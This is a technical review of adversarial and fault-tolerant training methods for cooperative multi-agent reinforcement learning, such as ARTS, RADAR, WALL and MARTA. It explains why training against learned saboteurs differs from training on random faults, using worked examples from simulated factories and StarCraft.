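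The saboteur can also be too strong. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a small cooperative game in which one of the adversary's actions gives both players −1 whatever the other player does, so the adversary always picks it. A factory robot could do something similar by blocking the only doorway. If its teammates get the same score whatever they do, the learning algorithm has no reason to prefer one of their actions over another. Useful training needs a saboteur that does real harm but leaves its teammates some way to limit it.

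The timing of updates also matters. If both sides learn simultaneously, the saboteur keeps up with the team, but each side has to adapt to a changing opponent. Alternating updates give the learner a steady target by keeping the other side fixed, but the fixed side becomes outdated if the turn is long. Alternating can also make the two sides cycle through the same strategies. For example, the team moves to the south aisle, the saboteur follows, and the team moves back north. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for training opposing teams of simulated robots, supports both schedules. Its developers found that alternating updates generally gave stable learning curves, and that simultaneous updates also produced sensible policies despite being less stable in theory.

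### ARTS: a loyal policy and a saboteur for every agent

Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, allow several members to turn against the team at once. Their Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS) replaces a fixed fraction $R$ of the team with saboteurs in every episode. With eight agents and $R = 0.5$, each loyal agent could face $\binom{7}{4} = 35$ different groups of four saboteurs, and training each group separately would soon become impractical. ARTS instead trains one loyal policy and one saboteur policy for each of the $N$ agents and mixes them at random, so eight agents need $2N = 16$ policies.

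The test task is a simulated factory with a 5 by 5 grid of machines. Each agent must complete four tasks at particular machines and then reach the exit. The team earns 1 point for each completed task and 1 point for each agent that leaves with its tasks done, and loses 0.1 points per step for each agent still at work. Agents travel along conveyor belts and can share a position only at certain hubs, so one agent can easily block another.

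With $N = 4$ and $R = 0.5$, one training episode goes like this:

1. The program draws two of the four agents at random, say agents 2 and 4. There are six possible pairs.
2. Agents 1 and 3 use their loyal policies, and agents 2 and 4 use their saboteur policies. The other four policies sit out.
3. The four agents act for up to 50 steps. The saboteurs know who is on which side, but the loyal agents don't.
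4. The program stores every step and updates a value function $Q$, which estimates the loyal side's return from the true state and all four actions. Suppose one step earns 1 point and $Q$ predicts 1.5 from the next step on. With the discount factor of 0.95, the new target for that step is $1 + 0.95 \times 1.5 = 2.425$.
5. The loyal policies of agents 1 and 3 learn from $Q$, and the saboteur policies of agents 2 and 4 learn from $-Q$. The same step is thus worth 2.425 to one side and −2.425 to the other.

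Each episode starts with a new draw, so each policy takes part in about half of them. When a side learns with QMIX, training requires an action from every policy on that side, including the two that did not take part. ARTS uses the actions those two policies would have chosen, but does not update the policies.

Both sides learn after every episode, and Phan and colleagues use the shared $Q$ to keep their learning in step. This works because $Q$ estimates only the loyal side's return, and the program flips the sign for the saboteurs. *HARL-A* points out that a single critic that learns from both sides' rewards at once is useless. The two rewards cancel, so its estimates shrink towards zero whichever side is winning.

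Because the loyal agents cannot tell which teammates are malicious, they cannot safely assume that any teammate will cooperate. ARTS teams performed better than ordinary teams when most members were malicious, though they seemed to rely somewhat less on all their teammates.

### QMixMax: one loyal agent against all the others

Phan and colleagues also developed a version of ARTS for the extreme case in which only one agent stays loyal. The others then form a single opponent. Minimax-Q, a 1994 method for two-sided games, values a situation by the best result the loyal side can secure against the opponent's most damaging reply. Finding that reply takes a lot of computation when the opponent is a group. Each agent in the simulated factory has six actions, so three saboteurs have $6^3 = 216$ joint actions and seven have 279,936.

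QMixMax avoids this search by training the saboteurs with QMIX. The mixing network in QMIX never lowers its estimate for the group when one member's own value rises. Each saboteur can therefore pick its own best action, and together these actions are the best for the group according to that estimate. For seven saboteurs, that means comparing 42 values instead of 279,936. If $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the saboteurs' choice in the next state $s'$, the learning target for loyal agent $i$, with the usual discounting, is

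$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a_i} Q(s', a_i, \mathbf{a}^*).$$

The QMixMax target is an approximation because it assumes that the loyal agent can respond to a choice the saboteurs have already made, whereas in Minimax-Q the saboteurs respond to the loyal agent's policy. If the values are accurate, the target is therefore at least as high as the true worst case.

QMixMax produced poor loyal policies but strong saboteurs. When Phan and colleagues put these saboteurs into four-agent teams trained by various methods, 67% of the loyal agents failed to finish, the highest figure for any set of saboteurs. Some of those agents might have failed even without saboteurs. With eight agents, saboteurs trained with a simpler learning method at $R = 0.75$ did more damage, and 71% of the loyal agents failed to finish.

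### RADAR: a changing number of saboteurs

In ARTS, the designer must choose $R$ without knowing how many members will fail. A follow-up paper, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), showed that the best ratio can change even when the task stays the same. In a four-agent version of the factory, a team trained without saboteurs did better on average than one trained with half its members replaced, but with sixteen agents, the team trained with saboteurs was clearly better.

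The RADAR method draws a new $R$ between 0 and 1 for each phase of ten episodes. If $R = 0.4$, two of the four agents are saboteurs in every episode of the phase, but which two changes from episode to episode. The loyal policies learn after one phase and the saboteurs after the next. The published rule rounds the number of saboteurs up. Taken literally, a team of four practically never trains with all its members loyal, and a quarter of its phases have no loyal members.

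QMIX's mixing network takes a fixed number of inputs, which makes it awkward to use when the size of a group changes. RADAR uses a simpler method called value decomposition, which estimates a group's value as the sum of its members' values and so works for groups of any size. It computes separate sums for the loyal agents and the saboteurs, because a single sum over both sides would cancel to zero. RADAR also multiplies the return by the fraction of agents that are loyal, which stops episodes with few saboteurs from dominating training.

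Phan and colleagues tested RADAR on two versions of the factory and two of a predator-prey game. They put each trained team together with agents from separate training runs, some cooperative and some hostile, and recorded its lowest score. RADAR's lowest score was higher than any other method's in three of the four tasks. In the smaller predator-prey game, ordinary methods did about as well. With unfamiliar cooperative partners, RADAR was slightly behind the ordinary methods in three tasks and ahead in the sixteen-agent factory. Training with a single loyal agent did poorly here too, because the saboteurs eventually learned to stall it.

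The test behind these scores was less severe than the term "worst case" implies, because the hostile agents had learned to defeat other teams. An attacker trained against the tested team itself might have done more damage. The hostile agents also came from versions of RADAR with a fixed ratio, which may favour RADAR over methods that had never faced such opponents.

### AdverSAR: alternating updates in search and rescue

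*AdverSAR* (Rahman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) applied alternating training to robots searching a 20 by 20 grid for missing targets. The program updates the searchers while the saboteur's policy stays fixed, then updates the saboteur while the searchers stay fixed. In the main design, each searcher earns a point for its own side at every step if it enters a cell that neither searcher has visited, and a point for the saboteur otherwise. The searchers also get a smaller bonus for exploring.

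The researchers compared four set-ups, each with two loyal searchers in the test. The test map was new to the robots, and the targets could be in either of two sets of positions. These are the average numbers of steps the searchers took to find the targets, with a limit of 18,000:

| Trained with | Reward for searchers | Saboteur in test | Positions A | Positions B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two searchers | New cells | No | 1,625 | 1,302 |
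| Three searchers | New cells | Yes, in place of the third | Over 18,000 | Over 18,000 |
| Two searchers and a saboteur | Finding targets | Yes | Over 18,000 | Over 18,000 |
| Two searchers and a saboteur | New cells | Yes | 290 | 789 |

The attack-trained team in the last row did very well, but the table does not show how much of this was due to training against a saboteur. The last two teams both trained against one but had different rewards. The team rewarded for finding targets learned where the targets were in training and went straight there in the test, where the targets had moved. The team in the second row is a better comparison because it had the same reward as the last team but trained without a saboteur. However, its third searcher had always covered the right side of the map, and no teammate took over that side when a saboteur replaced that searcher. The same gap might have appeared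 if the third searcher had just broken down.

The team with a saboteur searched faster than the pair without one, which is also odd. Tolerance of sabotage cannot explain this, because the pair faced no sabotage. Perhaps practice against the saboteur made the robots search better in general. Rahman and colleagues expected alternating updates to work better than simultaneous ones, but did not test this.

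### Small changes to everyone, or control of one

The methods above give the saboteur full control of a member. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, instead train each agent as if every other agent's action had shifted slightly against it. Their method, M3DDPG, is for continuous actions such as a steering angle. When agent $i$ learns, the algorithm changes each other agent's action $a_j$ by

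$$\hat\varepsilon_j = -\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j} Q_i,$$

which is a small step in the direction that lowers agent $i$'s value fastest. This takes only one extra gradient calculation and no separate saboteur. The shift also never goes stale, because the algorithm recalculates it at every update. But a small $\alpha$ prepares a robot for teammates that steer slightly wrong, and hardly for one that turns round and blocks the aisle. If $\alpha$ is too large, the calculation becomes inaccurate and the agents may fail to learn. M3DDPG came last in every RADAR test. Those tasks have only five or six separate actions, however, which may have put a method for continuous actions at a disadvantage.

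### Attacks on several members at once

Two recent methods, both able to attack several units at once, gave the strongest results in StarCraft II. The first is WALL, from *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Its attack first makes a random unit take the action that the team's own value function rates lowest, for one step. For the next three steps, it does the same to the teammates most likely to help that unit. It picks the teammates whose action values would change most after a learning update in response to the first attack. A learned model determines when the attack begins. The attack changes as the team learns because it uses the team's current value function.

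Lee and colleagues compared WALL with three older training methods. RARL trains against one attacker adapted to the team, RAP draws from several attackers, and ROMANCE uses a varied population of attackers that evolves during training. The table shows average win rates over six maps, in per cent. "Single-unit attacks" come from the ROMANCE population, trained afresh for the test.

| Training | No attack | Single-unit attacks | Wolfpack attack |
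|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL does best against the attack it trained on, as expected, but it also beats ROMANCE against ROMANCE's own kind of attack. Among the three older methods, the team that trained against a single attacker has the lowest win rate in every column, which suggests that training against a variety of attackers helps.

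Training against a less harsh attack produced a more robust team than training against the harshest one. Choosing the first victim at random worked better than always choosing the unit whose bad action would hurt the team most. In games with eight Marines, following up with attacks on three teammates gave the best result, and the team learned less well when the follow-up attacks hit four.

The second method, IBAL, comes from *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Its attacker tries to cut the units off from one another rather than directly reduce the reward. At the start of each episode, it splits the team at random into two groups and hides from each group what it would normally see of the other. At some steps, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those least connected to what the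 larger group is doing, which often makes the smaller group retreat.

The program strengthens the attack as the team improves, raising the maximum probability of replacing actions whenever the average success rate reaches a threshold. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' adaptive coach, it never lowers that maximum when the team does badly.

IBAL did better than WALL and the other methods tested, both across a range of attacks and when one or two random units were disabled. WALL's win rate dropped sharply under IBAL's attack, so its earlier score of 93.4% applies only to the particular attack used in that test. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on hostile actions for mostly assuming an explicit model of the attack and leaving open how a team could keep learning while some of its members are secretly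 compromised.

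## Why a random failure differs from deliberate sabotage

Training with random faults can reward different habits in the rest of the team than training against a saboteur, even when both take the same robot out of the team's control for the same length of time.

### An average and a minimum

Suppose that robot 3 of the four factory robots fails at the start of a shift. Whatever it does from then on follows some policy $\sigma$, whether it stands still, moves at random or blocks the busiest aisle. If the other robots follow their policies $\pi$, the two training objectives become

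$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{f\sim D}\big[J(\pi,f)\big]}_{\text{random faults}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\sigma}\ J(\pi,\sigma)}_{\text{sabotage}}$$

Each fault $f$ is a possible choice of $\sigma$, so both objectives use the same set of returns. Fault training maximises a weighted average of these returns, with weights the designer sets through $D$, while attack training maximises the lowest return.

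Training against attacks usually still averages over which team member is malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) also adds the return of a team with no malicious members to the objective, so that a team gains little from preparing for sabotage if it neglects its normal work.

Because of the minimum, a team can benefit from being unpredictable. Suppose a robot must carry a part through the north or the south aisle while robot 3 blocks one of them. The carrier scores a point if its aisle is clear and nothing if it is blocked. If robot 3 picks an aisle at random, the carrier averages half a point whatever it does. If robot 3 is a saboteur that has learned the carrier's habits, a carrier that always goes north scores nothing, while one that chooses by coin toss still averages half a point. Li and colleagues note that ordinary cooperative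 tasks always have an optimal policy without randomness, but tasks with a saboteur may not. Random faults from a fixed distribution are part of the environment's uncertainty, so a team trained on them never needs to randomize.

### A guarantee in one direction

Li and colleagues prove that every team with fixed policies has a worst possible saboteur. The team's return against this saboteur is a floor for its return under any fault $f$ in the same class:

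$$\min_{\sigma} J(\pi,\sigma)\ \le\ J(\pi,f).$$

Freezing and acting at random are both policies the saboteur could have chosen. So if the team earns 5 points against the worst saboteur in control of robot 3, it earns at least 5 on average when robot 3 fails in either of these ways.

The floor covers a failure only if the saboteur could have controlled the same team members at the same times. A saboteur in control from the first step could act like a healthy robot until step 20 and then stop, so its floor also covers faults that start late or come and go. The floor does not cover the failure of a second robot. It also does not cover a robot that disappears from the workspace if the saboteur could choose only among the robot's normal actions. If the designer has averaged over which robot turns bad, the floor holds only for that average, so the team might cope well with the loss of any one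 of three robots but fail if it loses the fourth.

The guarantee also requires a saboteur that minimises the team's reward. Giving such a saboteur control of a second robot can never raise the team's minimum reward, because the saboteur could always let that robot behave normally. This pattern need not hold for selfish teammates. In *Learning to Contest*, up to four of six agents could be free-riders, and a lone free-rider gained the most, with a score of 1.13 to 1.60, where 1 means free-riding brings no benefit. With two or more, the score fell towards 1 because there was less teamwork to exploit. Testing only with four free-riders would have missed the worst case.

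A policy with a high worst-case score can still be a poor choice for the faults that are likely to happen. Robots that never rely on each other may earn 5 points whatever a bad teammate does, while a team that relies on each other more earns 8 under random faults. The first team's guarantee holds, but under random faults it earns 3 points less.

The team's true worst-case return isn't usually known either. Its return against a learned saboteur $\hat\sigma$ is only an upper bound, because a stronger saboteur may exist. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* argues that training against every possible group of saboteurs leaves too little practice on each group, so the attackers remain weaker than the worst case and the team remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

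Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found this kind of exposure in contests between two simulated robots. They retrained a robot against an opponent that had learned to beat it, which protected it against that opponent. But the retrained robot was vulnerable to a new opponent trained against it, which used a different method and physically got in the way. Phan and colleagues make the same point about their own test suites, which can reveal flaws in a team but cannot prove that it has none.

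### How rarely chance produces a plan

There is no comparable guarantee in the other direction. A team may do well with a random teammate simply because the teammate almost never does the most harmful thing. Phan and colleagues' simulated factory, where agents have six actions and an episode lasts 50 steps, gives convenient numbers. Suppose that one particular sequence of five actions would do serious harm. A random member carries it out on a given attempt with probability

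$$\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{7{,}776}.$$

The sequence can start at any of 46 steps, so the chance that it occurs somewhere in an episode is at most $46/7{,}776$, or about 0.6%. If it does harm only at one moment, such as when a loaded teammate reaches the doorway, the chance is 1 in 7,776. A training run in that factory lasts 5,000 episodes. Even with a random member in every episode, the team has a roughly even chance of never seeing the sequence at that moment. For a sequence of ten actions, the chance per attempt is about 1 in 60 million.

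These figures are for one exact sequence, and most harmful plans have variants. If three of the six actions would serve the purpose at each of the five steps, a member acting at random succeeds once in 32 attempts on average. A robot acting at random can easily block a doorway for five steps if it is already there, but it is much less likely to leave its bench, reach the doorway just before a teammate and stay there.

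Longer training would not solve the problem, because the average gives rare events little weight. Suppose a habit gains the team 0.01 points per episode but loses it 20 points if a member performs the five-step sequence at the right moment. With a random member in every episode, the expected loss is $20/7{,}776$, about 0.003 points, so a perfectly trained team should keep the habit. A saboteur that knows the sequence would make the team lose 20 points every time.

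Random testing can miss such weaknesses too. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that it takes at least $1/\varepsilon$ episodes to become confident that an agent fails with a probability below $\varepsilon$. For the 1-in-7,776 sequence, a tester would need about 23,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. In their experiments, they searched for starting conditions that made a single agent fail. A simulated humanoid typically fell about once in 110,000 randomly chosen starts. They then trained a predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and used it to choose the most dangerous starts. This deliberate search typically found a fall within about 33 episodes.

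Gleave and colleagues compared random and deliberate behaviour directly in two-player contests. In one, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A blocker that moved at random, or applied no force to its joints, won less than 1% of the time. A blocker trained to defeat this particular runner won 86% of the time, although it had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. It never stood up, and won by lying in contorted positions that made the runner fall over or lose its way. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. These contests did not involve teams, but the random and trained blockers had the same body and could take the same actions.

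A saboteur inside a team can also exploit the cooperation its teammates have learned. Li and colleagues describe two cases from a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. In one, the saboteur walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last loyal marine alone against three enemies. In the other, it advanced as if to help. Two wounded teammates appeared to take this as support and fell back, exposing a third to enemy fire. A marine moving at random might occasionally do either, but not repeatedly at the moments when its teammates respond.

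### What random faults can guarantee

Results with random faults do limit the harm that a saboteur can do, though only loosely. Let $X$ be the team's shortfall in an episode: the most it could have earned minus what it did earn. This is never negative. Suppose that the bad member acts for $k$ steps, choosing each time from a set $A$ of actions. The probability of a complete episode $\tau$ is a product of terms for the environment, the healthy members and the bad member. Only the bad member's terms change when a saboteur $\sigma$ replaces a uniformly random policy $u$, so the others cancel:

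$$\frac{P_\sigma(\tau)}{P_u(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{k}\frac{\sigma(a_t\mid h_t)}{1/|A|}\ \le\ |A|^k.$$

No episode is therefore more than $|A|^k$ times as likely under sabotage as under random actions. Averaging the shortfall over all episodes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[X] = \sum_\tau P_\sigma(\tau)\,X(\tau)\ \le\ |A|^k \sum_\tau P_u(\tau)\,X(\tau) = |A|^k\,\mathbb{E}_u[X].$$

The last step needs a shortfall that is never negative, because a larger factor would make a negative number smaller. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) use the same argument for a different purpose, judging one policy from data that another collected. They call the exponential growth in such bounds the "curse of horizon".

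With six actions and five steps, the factor is 7,776. Suppose the team can lose at most 10 points, and loses 0.01 points on average when one member acts randomly. The bound then limits the loss from a saboteur to 78 points, which is more than the 10-point maximum. To guarantee that a saboteur causes a loss of at most one point, the average loss under random actions would have to be below about 0.00013 points. If the saboteur acts for all 50 steps of an episode, the factor is about $8\times10^{38}$.

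No factor smaller than 7,776 would work for every task. Suppose only one exact sequence of actions does harm, and it loses the team 10 points. A random member then loses the team $10/7{,}776$ points per attempt on average, while a saboteur loses it all 10, so the ratio is exactly 7,776. In most tasks the ratio is much smaller, but a good score with random teammates is not enough to determine how much smaller.

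The bound is weaker still for other kinds of fault. A uniformly random member takes each action with probability $1/|A|$, which is the best choice for a designer who doesn't know what the saboteur will do. A frozen robot only stays still, so every other action has probability zero and the ratio is infinite. A team's results with frozen robots alone therefore give no upper limit on the harm a moving robot could do.

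In some tasks, comparing individual situations gives a much tighter bound than comparing complete episodes. Jiang and Xie describe a task with one state and two actions, both of which lead back to the same state. The ratio for complete episodes doubles with every step, although an agent's actions have no later effect. Similarly, suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at each step, and the wrong one wastes a point. Over 50 steps, a random robot wastes 25 points on average and a saboteur wastes 50. The saboteur is only twice as bad, but the bound for complete episodes allows a factor of $2^{50}$.

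This works if random behaviour regularly reaches the situations a saboteur would seek out. If a wandering robot spends one step in a thousand in the doorway and a saboteur spends every step there, the factor is back to about 1,000.

### A constructed example

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the two objectives can favour different policies. A robot can carry out a joint plan with a partner, which scores 10 points if the partner is healthy, 4 if the partner acts at random and −10 if the partner is a saboteur. Working alone always scores 5. The robot can also give up 1 point to check the partner first, then carry out the joint plan if the partner seems healthy and work alone otherwise.

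Suppose 30% of partners are bad. The joint plan earns an average of $0.7\times10+0.3\times4=8.2$ points if bad partners act at random, and $0.7\times10-0.3\times10=4$ if they are saboteurs. Checking earns 9 points with a healthy partner and 4 with a bad one, or $0.7\times9+0.3\times4=7.5$ on average, if the check always works. If saboteurs behave well during the check, the robot loses 1 point on the check and 10 more from the sabotage, so the average falls to $0.7\times9-0.3\times11=3$.

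| Policy | Random partner | Saboteur that fails the check | Saboteur that passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 8.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Check first | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Work alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Training with random faults would teach the robot to carry out the joint plan without checking its teammate, while training against a saboteur that cannot pass the check would teach it to check. If the saboteur learns to pass, checking becomes the worst choice and the robot should work alone. A robot trained only against a saboteur that never learns to pass would still check, earning 7.5 points in training but 3 against a saboteur that can pass.

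More frequent random faults would not teach the robot to check. If a fraction $p$ of partners act at random, the joint plan earns $10-6p$ and checking earns $9-5p$, so the joint plan is better by $1-p$. When the partner is random, working alone earns only one point more than continuing the plan, and the check uses up that point. With a healthy partner, the check loses a point and gains nothing. Once more than five in six partners are faulty, the robot should work alone without checking.

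If the bad partners are saboteurs that fail the check, the joint plan earns $10-20p$, and checking is better once more than one partner in fifteen is bad. The warning is worth more in this case because avoiding a saboteur saves 15 points, compared with one point for avoiding a random partner.

This depends on the numbers. With 30% of partners acting at random, a check that lowered the score by less than 0.3 points would be worthwhile, and so would one that lowered it more if random partners did more damage. Random faults can therefore teach a team to detect broken members when working with them does enough harm. But the team only learns to recognise members that look broken, and a saboteur doesn't have to look broken.

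In Phan and colleagues' factory, the saboteurs approached the loyal agents to block their paths, and the loyal agents learned to keep away from everybody. Like working alone, this conservative policy gives up gains from teamwork to limit the harm a bad teammate can do. Some methods instead train agents to estimate which teammates are bad. Random teammates do not pursue anyone, so they give agents much less reason to avoid everybody.

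### When the difference is small

The difference shrinks if the task is short or offers few actions. With two actions and two steps, a random member carries out any given plan one time in four, so a saboteur can do at most four times as much damage as a random member does on average. A team trained on random failures would encounter every possible plan many times in a few hundred episodes.

The difference also shrinks when almost any mistake is fatal, because a random member will soon make one. If one of six actions ruins the task at every step, a random member avoids it for 50 steps only about once in 9,000 episodes, so a saboteur can hardly do worse. This probably helps explain why a single random unit was nearly as damaging as a learned saboteur in Lin and colleagues' StarCraft battles. A penalty shootout that Gleave and colleagues studied may be another case, since a kicker that misses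 loses even if the goalkeeper does nothing. Random or limp goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time, far more often than the random or limp blockers.

Spare capacity can make both kinds of failure almost harmless. If any three robots can do all the work and the fourth cannot get in their way, it matters little whether the fourth is broken or hostile. Mguni and colleagues observe that one agent's failure does disproportionate damage in small teams, because few others can take over. But larger teams do not always have more spare capacity. In Phan and colleagues' factory, random replacements stopped more than half of the loyal agents from finishing only in teams of eight, probably because the conveyor belts were more crowded. The most effective saboteurs stopped 71%, but the two results are hard to compare because the random agents made up half of the team and those saboteurs three quarters.

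Random failures can closely imitate sabotage when a saboteur has few ways to do harm. If all it can do is stand idle from the start, it looks the same as a crashed robot, and the team's average and minimum performance are the same. If it can also choose where to stop, a designer can come close to the worst case by freezing robots at random places. With 25 places to stop, a random freeze hits the worst one in 4% of episodes, which is often enough for the team to learn a way round it. A saboteur that can also choose when to stop is harder to imitate, because the random freeze must then happen in the right place just as a teammate needs to pass.

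## Learning when a failure does most harm

Random failures seldom come at the most harmful moment, such as when a robot freezes just as a loaded teammate reaches a doorway. In *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm), a training method in which a learning algorithm picks such moments, choosing which agent fails and when. The failed agent then acts either at random or as harmfully as it can. Mguni and colleagues presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, with a new title and added tests in StarCraft battles.

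### The Switcher and the Adversary

MARTA adds two learners to the training program, the Switcher and the Adversary. At every step, the Switcher decides whether an agent should fail, and which one. In a team of four factory robots it has five choices, since it can pick any one robot or none, and in a team of $N$ it has $N+1$. The Adversary learns a faulty policy for each robot. If the Switcher picks robot 3, the Adversary's action for robot 3 replaces the one robot 3's own policy chose, and the other robots' actions are unchanged. Only one robot can fail at a time, but robot 3 may fail at one step and robot 1 at the next. The coach that Zhao and colleagues used, by contrast, sets only how often agents fail and leaves the rest to chance.

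The designer chooses what kind of faulty policy the Adversary uses. The policy can pick actions uniformly at random, like a broken machine, which makes the training resemble ordinary fault training except that the faults come at harmful moments. Or it can learn to lower the team's reward, which makes the training close to training against a teammate that is malicious only some of the time.

The team, the Adversary and the Switcher all learn at the same time from one shared replay memory. The team and the Adversary use the same learning method, such as QMIX, and the Switcher uses soft actor-critic, a standard method for a single agent. In the pseudocode, a fault stays on the same robot until a random draw ends it. Mguni and colleagues list probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95 that a fault ends at each step, so it lasts between one and two steps on average unless the Switcher picks the same robot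 again. After training, the designer discards the Switcher and the Adversary, and the finished team runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### When a fault is worth its cost

The Switcher wants the team to earn as little as possible, but it pays a cost $c$ whenever it makes a robot fail. If $g_t$ is its choice at step $t$, with 0 for nobody, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + c\,\mathbb{1}[g_t \neq 0]\big)\Big].$$

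Let $V_0(s)$ be the team's expected return from situation $s$ if nobody fails now, and $V_i(s)$ its expected return if robot $i$ fails now and the others respond as well as they can. Both allow for whatever the Switcher does later. The Switcher should cause a fault only if

$$V_0(s) - \min_i V_i(s) > c,$$

and it should then pick the robot with the lowest $V_i$. Mguni and colleagues derive this condition from the Switcher's objective. Their first version printed the subtraction the other way round, which would trigger faults where they do least harm, and the revised version corrects it.

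Here are three situations on the factory floor, with invented numbers. In each, robot 3 is the one whose failure would hurt most.

| Where robot 3 is | Return if it works | Return if it fails | Loss | Fault at $c=5$? | At $c=1$? | At $c=0.1$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the charger | 10.00 | 9.95 | 0.05 | No | No | No |
| On the open floor | 10.00 | 9.70 | 0.30 | No | No | Yes |
| In the doorway with the last part | 10.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | No | Yes | Yes |

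With $c=1$, a fault in the doorway gains the Switcher $4-1=3$ points, while a fault on the open floor would lose it 0.7 points, so the team practises only with doorway faults. With $c=5$, no fault is worthwhile for the Switcher, so the team trains without any.

As $c$ approaches zero, even the failure at the charger becomes worth causing. An Adversary that has learned the worst action does at least as much harm as the robot's own action would, so a fault never leaves the Switcher worse off when $c$ is zero. The Switcher can then keep some robot faulty at every step, which is ordinary training against a saboteur, except that the saboteur can move from robot to robot. If faulty robots act randomly instead, the Switcher should leave a robot alone when its own choices are worse than random ones, as they may be early in training, even if $c$ is zero.

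The right value of $c$ depends on the scale of the reward. In one of the test games, a good team earns just under 1 point in total, so with $c = 1$ no fault could be worth causing. In another, teams finish with between −25 and −54 points, and $c = 1$ would hardly restrain the Switcher.

### A fixed number of faults

Because a good value of $c$ is hard to guess, Mguni and colleagues also describe MARTA-B, a variant that gives the Switcher a budget of $n$ faults. The state includes the number of faults remaining, so the Switcher can decide whether to use a fault now based on how many are left and what it could do with them later.

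Suppose the Switcher has one fault left, and using it now would take 2 points from the team. There is a 70% chance that a robot will soon enter the doorway with the last part, where a fault would take 4 points. Waiting would take $0.7\times4=2.8$ points on average, so the Switcher should wait. If the chance were 40%, waiting would take only 1.6 points on average, and the Switcher should act now. With a limited number of faults, it should use one only when the immediate harm exceeds the harm it can expect from saving that fault for later. This threshold rises when better opportunities are likely and falls to zero near the end.

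A designer may find it easier to set a limit of three faults than to choose a penalty in points. However, the formal constraint limits the total number of faults across all training episodes. If the Switcher reached this limit early, the team would finish training without any more faults and could lose the habits it had learned. A separate limit for each episode would avoid this.

### What the convergence proofs cover

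Training three kinds of learner at once could easily cycle without converging, as alternating training against a saboteur sometimes does. Mguni and colleagues prove that it converges in a simplified setting. They assume the Adversary always gives its best response, which leaves a game between the team and the Switcher, and show that this game has exactly one minimax value, the return the team can secure against the most harmful choice of faults.

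The proof uses an update that revises an estimate $v$ of the value of each situation:

$$(Tv)(s) = \min\Big\{\,c + \min_{i,\,a_i}\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\ \ \max_{\mathbf a} Q(s,\mathbf a)\Big\}.$$

Here $Q(s,\mathbf a)$ is the reward for joint action $\mathbf a$ plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. The first term is the result if the Switcher makes robot $i$ fail and takes the penalty for doing so, and the second is the result if it does nothing. Applying the update to two different sets of estimates multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a gap of 100 points falls to at most 90, then 81, and is below 1 after 44 updates. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same answer from any starting estimates.

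Mguni and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning reaches this answer when it stores a separate table entry for every situation and joint action. Four robots with six actions each have $6^4=1{,}296$ joint actions in every situation, so such tables soon become impractical. A second theorem shows that when values are estimated as weighted sums of fixed features, the learned values end up at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times as far from the true ones as the best possible weighted sum. This factor is about 7 when $\gamma=0.99$, so a poor choice of features can still give poor values. They also prove convergence for the version with a budget.

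The theorems assume that the Switcher causes only finitely many faults. This holds for any task with a time limit, but in a task that never ends, a Switcher with no penalty for faults would cause infinitely many. The update also lets the healthy robots choose their actions after the failed robot has chosen in the same step. In the earlier example with two aisles, the carrier could then see which aisle robot 3 was blocking and would always score its point, instead of half a point on average. The value in the proof can therefore be higher than what the team can guarantee, as with QMixMax.

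Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees do not extend to deep neural networks, which all the teams in their experiments use. The proofs show that the problem MARTA tries to solve has a definite answer, but experiments are needed to tell whether a particular training run gets near it.

### How the experiments set the faults

The first version used three games. In Traffic Junction, cars must cross a grid of roads without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, agents of differing strength collect food, and they can collect an item only if the agents beside it have enough combined strength. In SimpleTag, several pursuers try to catch a fleeing target. The revised version added StarCraft.

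Either the same agent was faulty in every episode (the simple form) or any agent could fail at any step (the complex form). At each step, a fault occurred with probability $p$, which was between 0.1 and 0.4 in the main comparison. The faulty agent acted either uniformly at random or according to a "worst-case" policy. In aligned tests, the choice of agent and the faulty behaviour followed the same rules as in training, while in shifted tests at least one of the two changed.

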